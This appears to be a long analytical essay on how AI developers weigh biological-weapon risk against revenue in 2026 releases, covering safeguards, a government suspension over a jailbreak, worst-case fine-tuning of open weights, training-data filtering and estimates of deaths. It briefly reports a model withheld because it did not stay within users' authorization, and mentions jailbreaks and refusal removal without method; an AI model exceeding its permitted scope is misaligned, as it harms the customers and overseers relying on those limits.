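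At the top of that range, about 0.2% a year, a catastrophe costing $10 trillion represents an expected loss of $20 billion a year. That figure covers all the danger from novel weapons, including what would exist without Mythos 5. If an unprotected model raised the danger by a tenth, it would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss. thezvi considers the assumed chances of an attempt and of use too low, which would make the true figure higher.

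Anthropic could avoid most of this harm by splitting the release, losing only the revenue from biologists who needed answers they could not get from Fable and who could not get access to Mythos. Its decision is therefore consistent both with taking the danger seriously and with wanting to sell its best model as soon as possible. These motives would lead to different decisions only if no safeguard were good enough to allow a public launch.

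### The government's shutdown of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to make sure it complied. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

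The government was concerned about cyberattacks, not biology. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

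*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. According to Antena 3, the government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic announced that it had blocked the ways around its safeguards. The fix presumably covered only the known methods, since Anthropic had said in June that perfect resistance to such methods was probably impossible for any developer.

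Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If Fable 5 had accounted for a hypothetical tenth of sales and its customers had bought nothing in its place, the shutdown would have cost about $160 million. The real loss was probably smaller because Anthropic's other models stayed available, though some customers may have moved to competitors permanently.

Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. This is probably true if the standard forbids selling a model with any known jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. In the system card, Anthropic had described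 breaking Fable's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

But the government had not told Anthropic what standard it was using, so the company was criticizing the strictest version of a rule it could only guess at. Officials could instead ask whether a jailbreak gives attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic argued that this jailbreak did not. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but others could test the claim by trying the same task on GPT-5.5. Anthropic also supported giving the government power to block unsafe launches, as long as the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

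Narrow jailbreaks may matter more in biology than they did in this hacking case. A hacker gains little from finding one known flaw, but an attacker stuck on one or two steps of making a biological weapon might need only a single answer. Allowing release despite any number of narrow jailbreaks could therefore be too lax for biology, but requiring developers to prevent them all would keep nearly every capable hosted model off the market unless its developer removed the dangerous knowledge.

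### Models the companies kept back

OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably limit itself to what users had permitted. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.1 Terra the following month, so it kept its place in the market despite losing one product.

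OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer can abandon a launch on safety grounds. It is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to biological risk, because the harm would fall on different people. A model that exceeds its permissions might delete a customer's files or break into someone else's computers, and the customer would blame OpenAI. But if a model helped a stranger make a biological weapon, paying customers would not be harmed until an attack happened. OpenAI therefore had a much stronger commercial reason to hold back Astra than it would have had to hold back a model that posed an equal biological risk.

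Anthropic has also kept a model back. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to use this "Model 2" only internally. thezvi suggests this may be because the model is specialised for the company's own work, because it is too dangerous to sell, or because Anthropic does not want to speed up its rivals.

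A company can profit from such a model without selling it. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Model 2 helps build the next product a few weeks sooner, Anthropic recovers some of the income it gave up. Keeping the model internal also prevents customers from misusing it, though employees or thieves still could. Anthropic protected the model's weights only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not aim to stop the most capable states. thezvi considers that inadequate for a model this strong.

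The companies continued to sell models while taking precautions in the autumn. GPT-Rosalind-6 had a restricted release in October, and Anthropic delayed training by six weeks in November. No leading developer is publicly known to have abandoned a finished hosted model because of biological risk alone.

### Decisions outsiders never hear about

The known cases are a biased sample of release decisions. Anthropic itself announced the protections on Opus 4 and the restrictions on Mythos, and OpenAI itself explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The harmful answers from ChatGPT became public mainly because people talked to a newspaper. If a company considered a safeguard, found it too expensive and launched the model without it, outsiders would probably hear nothing unless someone leaked the decision or an attack followed.

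Public information could give a badly wrong picture of how careful companies are. Suppose companies make ten careful decisions and ten careless ones, then announce eight of the careful ones, while two of the careless ones leak. Eight of the ten decisions the public knows about would be careful, although only half of all twenty were. News coverage can create the opposite bias, because journalists have little reason to write about a launch where the safeguards worked.

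Companies also have reasons to withhold bad news. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has said AI companies lack an incentive to be honest about the risks because so much money and power is at stake.

Anthropic's Risk Reports reveal more than most disclosures, including mistakes that make the company look careless. But they can arrive late. The gap in the contractors' classifiers closed in April 2026, and the public learned of it in August, two months after the launch of Fable 5. The published version also has redactions. thezvi sees the report as good news only if the failures in it are representative of those Anthropic left out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it had not.

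## Release decisions on open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot reroute biology questions, tighten a classifier after launch or reserve a permissive version for vetted laboratories, which are options that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2026. It also gives up an obvious source of income, because anyone with the right hardware can run the model without paying. Companies publish weights anyway, and their reasons affect how much they want to spend on safeguards.

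### Why companies give models away

A free model can make money for a company that sells something else. Economists call two products complements when a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other, as cheap printers do for ink. A cloud provider can rent out the computers that run a free model, and a social network can use outside developers' improvements to the model in its own products. For example, a hypothetical company with $100 billion a year in advertising sales spends $500 million training a model and publishes the weights. If the resulting improvements raise its advertising sales by 1%, it takes in an extra $1 billion a year.

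Free models can also hurt a rival that charges for its own. According to Commey, Meta said developers could run its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o and acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on its models. If enough people do, Meta's tools may become a technical standard, which would make its later products easier to adopt.

A lesser-known company can win users and attention by publishing a model's weights, and may find it easier to recruit researchers who want others to use their work. It can still charge for access to a hosted version. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run K3, so most customers will find it easier to pay someone to host it.

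Governments encourage open release too. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. US limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained.

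Most of the rewards for publishing a model's weights grow with the number of people who use the model. A safeguard that makes the model less useful reduces those rewards, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on people outside the company. Commey therefore expects some companies to publish weights when society would be better off if they did not, especially where liability is weak.

### Why an irreversible release needs a stricter test

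The developer of a hosted model can update its filters, cut off a user or shut the system down. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that none of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

An open-weight release can cause much more expected harm than a hosted release of the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, and that in this case it would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the developer of a hosted version fixes the problem after three months, the expected harm is $25 million. If attackers can use an open-weight version for five years, it is $500 million, twenty times as much. A test result that justifies a hosted release may therefore not justify an open one.

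The five-year figure is a guess. Better search tools and further training can make old weights more dangerous than they were at release, but newer models may also overtake them, after which the old weights add little risk.

Publishing weights also makes mistakes harder to discover. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of Claude use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic could not be sure that anyone intended harm, and the people in its published case studies were working scientists. But it could investigate the activity and block accounts. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

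### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its staff tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to remove the refusals and make the model as capable in biology as possible. OpenAI did not publish the retrained version.

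The study assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Zhang complains that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their tests hard to interpret.

| Compared with | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, on four in-house biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
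| o3, on tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on the SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, on the in-house tests | Generally the best, sometimes by very little |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, OpenAI's threshold for serious help to novices. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary version.

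Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available, but would not significantly advance it. They say these results contributed to the decision to release the models.

OpenAI probably lost few sales by releasing the weights, because in the same month it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept on its own servers. The case therefore shows that OpenAI would pay for a serious test before publishing weights, but not whether it would have accepted a result that ruled out releasing a valuable product.

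### Whether other open models are a fair baseline

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals' models, so the rival models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. The true gap between gpt-oss and the best of them may have been smaller than the table suggests.

The comparison with o3 provides only limited reassurance. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, although the model had outscored virologists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated perhaps a 35% chance that a well-tested o3 was above the companies' thresholds. If it was, a model of similar ability may have been too. OpenAI could also monitor what people asked o3, which it cannot do with gpt-oss.

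Test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the full DeepSeek R1 needs several. An attacker who could not run R1 might be able to run gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss could add risk even if the two models had identical scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this.

The baseline also rises with every release, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by checking whether the retrained model reached its High capability threshold.

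### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025 Greenblatt estimated what would happen if companies published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compared this with a world in which nobody published such weights and hosted models had good safeguards. The estimate has four steps:

1. The open-weight models would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year.
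2. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people.
3. The models would therefore cause perhaps 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation.
4. At $1 million to $10 million per death, to allow for wider economic damage, the expected cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The third step involves generous rounding up. An added chance of exactly 0.1% a year and a toll of 30 million give 30,000 deaths a year, at a cost of $30 billion to $300 billion. To reach 100,000 deaths a year, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt an attack, and he worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

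A company that counted only its own losses would reach a much lower figure. If it could lose at most $100 billion and was certain to be blamed, an added chance of 0.33% a year would have an expected cost to it of $330 million a year, which is at most 0.33% of the damage in Greenblatt's estimate.

Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were large enough to justify these deaths. Open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to GDP, on top of what the same models would add as hosted products. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models are limited, and cites an estimate that all open-source software contributes about 2.2% to GDP. The extra benefit from open weights would have to equal about 5% to 45% of that contribution, so his doubt is reasonable but unproven.

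#### Why he would not campaign against release

Greenblatt is more worried about people losing control of much more powerful AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thinks open-weight models reduce this danger because they let outside safety researchers study and modify them and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He also thinks a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging.

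On Greenblatt's numbers, even a tiny benefit from open weights would outweigh the deaths. A year's toll of 100,000 is about 0.001% of the world's population, so open weights would offset it by cutting expected deaths from 20% of humanity to 19.999%. Nobody can measure such a small effect. Open weights could also raise expected deaths, because they help more developers build powerful AI, as Greenblatt notes. His case for tolerating release therefore depends much more on judgment than his estimate of the harm does.

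He would not campaign for release either. He thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He wants pressure on companies to keep their existing promises, test their models properly, remove virology from the training data of open-weight models and support screening of DNA orders.

#### Objections and what would change the answer

One commenter argued that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could give researchers most of the benefit by publishing small models, which will become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt replied that some researchers do use fairly large models and that he expected this to increase, but he accepted that further open releases might hardly matter. The objection is serious because the benefit to safety research is a large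 part of his reason for tolerating the deaths.

Another commenter pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers greatly reduces the risk, but said a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the 0.1% probability he had assumed. Someone else thought that figure was too low.

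A few years of experience will not show how much open-weight models raise the risk of a pandemic. Even if they added 0.33 percentage points to the annual risk, there would be a 99.7% chance that they would not cause a pandemic in any given year.

Greenblatt said he would probably oppose open release once models could speed up AI research by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. He might also change his mind if AI developers gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models, since open weights would then add less benefit. Better screening of DNA orders would directly reduce deaths.

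### Whom restriction delays

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that keeping weights private can prevent most of the harm. Commey questions this because a state or a rich criminal group might get a similar capability anyway, by stealing the weights, copying a hosted model's behaviour or using a foreign open-weight model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains security software may have none of these options. Restricting a model could then delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

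In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate λ (lambda) measures how fast this happens, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If t is the number of years since the decision and q is how useful the model is to the group, then an open release gives the group this much extra capability, on average:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

The slower a group is at finding a substitute, the more it gains from a release. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give these results after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone:

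| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the model is restricted | Added chance of access if the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

If only the first two groups existed, the release would help defenders more than it helped attackers. Opportunistic attackers can reverse this. They have little money or skill and would use a model only if it were easy to get, so restricting access stops nearly all of them.

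Suppose that full access would let defenders prevent $1 billion of harm, sophisticated attackers cause $1 billion, and opportunists cause $500 million. On balance, the release prevents about $110 million of harm if opportunists are excluded and causes about $390 million if they are included.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. For open weights with safeguards, Commey assumes that sophisticated users will remove the safeguards but many casual users will not. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards.

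Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best almost as often as open weights with safeguards. Controlled access also did much better when opportunists were assumed to misuse models more. It came out best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least such misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

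### How well the model fits biology

Commey's evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity, where defenders can act faster than in biology. The baseline assumes that defenders chosen for early access need about five months on average to put protection in place. Under the baseline assumptions, the best early-access window is 1.72 years, which gives these defenders about a 72% chance of having protection in place before attackers get a substitute or the weights become public.

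If defenders needed an average of five years, as they might for a vaccine, and nothing else changed, their chance would fall to about 15%. Early access for defenders would look much less attractive, although they could deploy some measures, such as better screening of DNA orders, sooner than a vaccine.

Biology also has fewer defenders who depend on open weights than software security does. A volunteer programmer can fix a flaw that a large company missed, but relatively few organisations can develop a vaccine or screen DNA orders, and an AI developer could give many of them trusted access to its model. Open weights would matter most to researchers who could not get this access, including those in countries the developer does not serve.

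Biology also differs from cybersecurity in which attackers benefit from an open model. A state with an established weapons programme may gain little because it already employs experts. The largest gain might go to people with little training, who are the strongest reason for restriction in Commey's model. But the Active Site trial did not establish that 2025 models made novices more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Commey's argument for openness is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, but how much weaker depends on how much models can help novices with physical work.

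### Filtering the training data

Since users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, a developer might do better to stop the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full set of training text and others on a set without documents related to dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents.

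The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about knowledge related to biological threats, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering held up through more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had.

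The filtered models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in the prompt. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. According to the study, a model adds less danger when the information is easy to find, because the attacker could read it directly. However, a capable model might still help an attacker understand and apply it.

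The experiment's retraining attacks were also small. Each used about 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 of computing at an illustrative $3 an hour, whereas OpenAI's study assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. The models were far weaker than the leading ones, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not help with laboratory work. A larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

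A filter also has to remove enough data to limit what the model learns. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data the company had not halved. Gpt-oss could presumably learn much the same things from the half that remained.

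Computing costs are a weak reason not to filter training data. The filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used less than 1% as much computing as training the models, taking 80 processors a day and a half, or about $8,600 at the same illustrative price. The larger commercial cost is that filtering may put off researchers who want a model that knows virology. That matters less for a small model aimed at programmers, as one of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out, because customers who need help with biology will usually choose a larger model.

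### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models now trail the leading closed models by months. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Epoch AI estimates a similar gap in general ability, three to seven months, so four months is plausible for the open-weight models that catch up fastest.

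The gap between open-weight and closed models also appears to be short in biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

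Guerra's team at RAND found that several open-weight models were about as capable as the leading closed ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". But she stresses that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In August she said most dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

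The leading developers of open-weight models include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. Few open-weight developers test their models the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

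Evidence about particular companies is more limited and partly out of date. Ho and Berg's June 2025 review found no published evidence of biological tests by DeepSeek or Mistral. The review by Paskov and colleagues ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so neither review covers the newest models.

Safeguards on hosted models prevent less when open-weight models catch up quickly. In the earlier example of 1,000 novice attackers, the safeguards would prevent only about 0.67 of the two additional successes a year if all the novices switched to an equally capable open-weight model after four months. The safeguards would prevent more if some attackers could not run the open model, or if its developer had filtered the training data well.

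## Whether leaders would knowingly accept the risk

The claim that AI leaders would accept a risk of mass death for economic reasons can mean three things. A leader might read an estimate of how many people a release could kill and approve the release anyway. A leader might approve it when nobody has made a serious estimate. Or a leader might think the danger unacceptable but still go ahead because they expect a rival to release a similar model.

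### What would count as evidence

| What the leader does | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a release with an estimate of deaths in hand | Internal documents or sworn testimony that show the estimate and the approval | A profitable release that the leader stopped because of such an estimate |
| Approves it without a serious estimate | Rushed tests, or staff requests for more time that the leader turned down | Long trials and outside reviewers, with time to act on what they find |
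| Approves it because a rival would | Board papers that cite the rival, or safeguards that weaken after its launch | Safeguards that stay stricter than the rival's at a real cost |

A leader can accept some risk of deaths without doing anything wrong. Car makers know that people will die in their cars every year, and few people think they should stop selling them. An internal estimate of deaths would therefore not show wrongdoing by itself. That would depend on whether the benefits to society justified the risk, and whether the company had turned down a cheap safeguard.

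Anthropic came fairly close to publishing such an estimate in its August 2026 Risk Report, which put the chance of a catastrophe from a novel weapon at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. But that range covers the risk from every source, so it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic approved a particular number of deaths from its own product.

Greenblatt, who estimated the deaths from open-weight models, argued that if a company lacked the right safeguards but believed releasing its model was worth the expected deaths, it should have stated how many it expected and explained its reasoning. A commenter replied that no legal team would approve such a statement, even if the benefits clearly outweighed the harms. Another worry in the discussion was that publicity about what a model can do might lead more people to try it. One suggestion was to give the estimate to an outside body, which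 would decide whether to publish it.

The remark about lawyers is probably right, so readers can't tell from a company's silence whether it has calculated the expected deaths. Lawyers may also discourage staff from writing down any estimate, because victims could later use it in court.

Leaders may also lack risk estimates for innocent reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. A leader who releases a model before anyone can measure its danger may be facing that dilemma. There is more reason for suspicion when the leader could easily have obtained better evidence. A company has chosen not to know the risk if it gives testers a week when a few more weeks would have answered an important question.

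Going ahead because of a rival is the hardest of the three to prove, since a leader can cite competition sincerely or as an excuse. One check is whether the company keeps safeguards that its rivals lack. For about eight weeks in 2025, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly than OpenAI protected o3.

### The case that leaders would accept it

The argument has four premises:

1. The gain from a release is near and fairly certain.
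2. An attack is improbable, and most of its victims would be strangers.
3. If this company holds back, a rival will go ahead.
4. The leader believes that the world is better off if this company leads.

A leader who believed all four claims could release a dangerous model without feeling guilty. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or cruel, so it is more plausible than the usual picture of an executive trading lives for money.

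#### Ruin and the near gain

A government can take away the gain from releasing a model, so the gain is less certain than the argument implies. US officials forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. An attack that investigators traced to a model could also destroy the company that sold it. Anthropic's owners, for example, could lose about $1.1 trillion.

The prospect of ruin deters leaders less than that figure suggests. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss to the owners is $110 million, which is less than the profit of about $130 million that a four-week delay cost Anthropic in the earlier example. A leader who compared only expected losses wouldn't wait four weeks, even if waiting removed the danger completely.

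Founders may not judge the risk by its expected loss, though. An index fund loses little when one company collapses, but a founder could lose both a fortune and a life's work. A founder might pay far more than $110 million to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, so the prospect of ruin probably restrains founders more than it restrains ordinary shareholders.

#### Conscience, prison and the distant victim

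Most people would find it unbearable to have helped cause a pandemic, but outsiders can't tell how strongly a particular executive would feel this. Amodei has at least thought about how to manage the risk. The Irish Times reported that at a company event in June 2026, he said trusted-access programmes would be necessary for the sciences and that Anthropic could "piggyback" on the rules drug companies already follow for dangerous materials.

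People are most likely to act on their conscience when the harm is vivid to them. A leader who made 20 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, would have a 99.8% chance of never seeing one. After seeing no catastrophe, that leader would come to believe the warnings were exaggerated.

An executive who signed a document estimating thousands of deaths from a model's release would be easier to convict of recklessness than one who never asked for an estimate. The threat of prison may therefore discourage estimates more than releases. A law requiring an estimate before every major release would remove the advantage of not asking for one.

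#### Rivals and the state

When a government can bind every company at once, a company's leaders can no longer use a rival's careless release as an excuse. But the June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic, and leaders who expect the government to punish one company and leave its competitors alone have even more reason to worry about falling behind.

#### Staff and the leader's mission

It is convenient for a company's leader to believe that the world is safest with that company in front. Five leaders can each believe this about their own companies, but at most one of them can be right.

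Staff who joined because they cared about safety could refuse to work on a reckless release. But OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring Altman back, not to stop a release, and a long delay could make employees' shares less valuable. Staff are most likely to revolt when they can see what management is doing, so the risk of a revolt also gives a careless leader a reason to keep biological test results within a small group.

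In a comment on Zvi's *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Radford Neal argued that Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta and Elon Musk's control of xAI might be comparatively good, since neither man wants to die. In a corporate bureaucracy, he wrote, no individual may be able to change the decision. This is a fair point about responsibility, but a founder whom nobody can overrule can also make a bad decision that a committee would have stopped.

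### Companies that would not stop for a larger risk

AI companies also face warnings that future systems might escape human control and kill everyone. In a forum discussion of biological safeguards, one participant asked how much to expect from companies that clearly didn't plan to stop because of that larger danger.

The participant liked the principle that a company's benefits should notably exceed the harm it risks, so that it could, for example, insure its activities. For existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), the participant thought this would require a total risk below about 0.25%. The companies would probably have to shut down to meet that limit, and they had no intention of doing so. The participant was therefore unsure about demanding that companies act responsibly over smaller costs, such as $30 billion a year, particularly if the demands made the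 larger danger worse.

A company that won't shut down over the risk of extinction may still take measures to prevent a pandemic, because they cost far less. Shutting down would cost the company its whole business, while classifiers against biological weapons make up close to 5% of Anthropic's inference costs for some models. The same forum participant thought that stronger defences against jailbreaks, combined with unrestricted access for researchers, probably passed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

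The companies' refusal to stop despite the larger danger is more informative about what a developer would do if no safeguard worked and it had to either withhold its flagship model or release it unprotected. It suggests that the developer might release the model. No leading developer is publicly known to have faced that choice over biology.

### What experts think competition does

The largest recent survey on these pressures is Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

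The experts considered 24 risks but estimated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. More than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
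|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |

"Competitive dynamics" meant developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Its severity score matched the highest in the study. The experts expected mitigations to reduce the chance of it causing a catastrophe by more than half, which suggests they didn't see the race as unstoppable. Saeri and colleagues caution that the drop may partly reflect the high starting point, since a large risk has more room to fall.

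None of these percentages is the chance of a deadly biological attack. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, and the weapons category includes autonomous weapons as well as pathogens.

The percentages may also be too high. The team could track responses from 826 people whom the team or their own colleagues had invited, and only 163 of them finished the survey. Other participants volunteered. People who already worry about AI may be more willing to complete a long survey about its dangers, and specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

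The experts rated users and the public as most vulnerable, and developers and governments as most responsible for reducing the risks, but they did not rate leaders' motives. Their ratings match the economic theory, but many of the experts know the theory, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. They also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, though less so than users and the public, because developers face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

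### What people inside the companies say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government, and more signed later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that automation.

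The letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies feel unable to stop alone. Several went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain said it was in companies' and countries' interest to "push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off if the technology arrived more slowly, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

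These statements describe going ahead because others would, not leaders approving an estimate of deaths. They are also mainly about AI that builds better AI, rather than a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. A leader could sign the letter sincerely and still have no excuse for poor biological safeguards, because a company can have good ones without leaving the race to build such AI.

Signing the letter also required little of the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises it for this, because people could support preparing tools for pacing research without agreeing that it was time to use them. This led many people to sign, but their signatures are little evidence of who would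 accept a delay that cost them money.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. Altman told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the letter came only days after the same companies championed openness.

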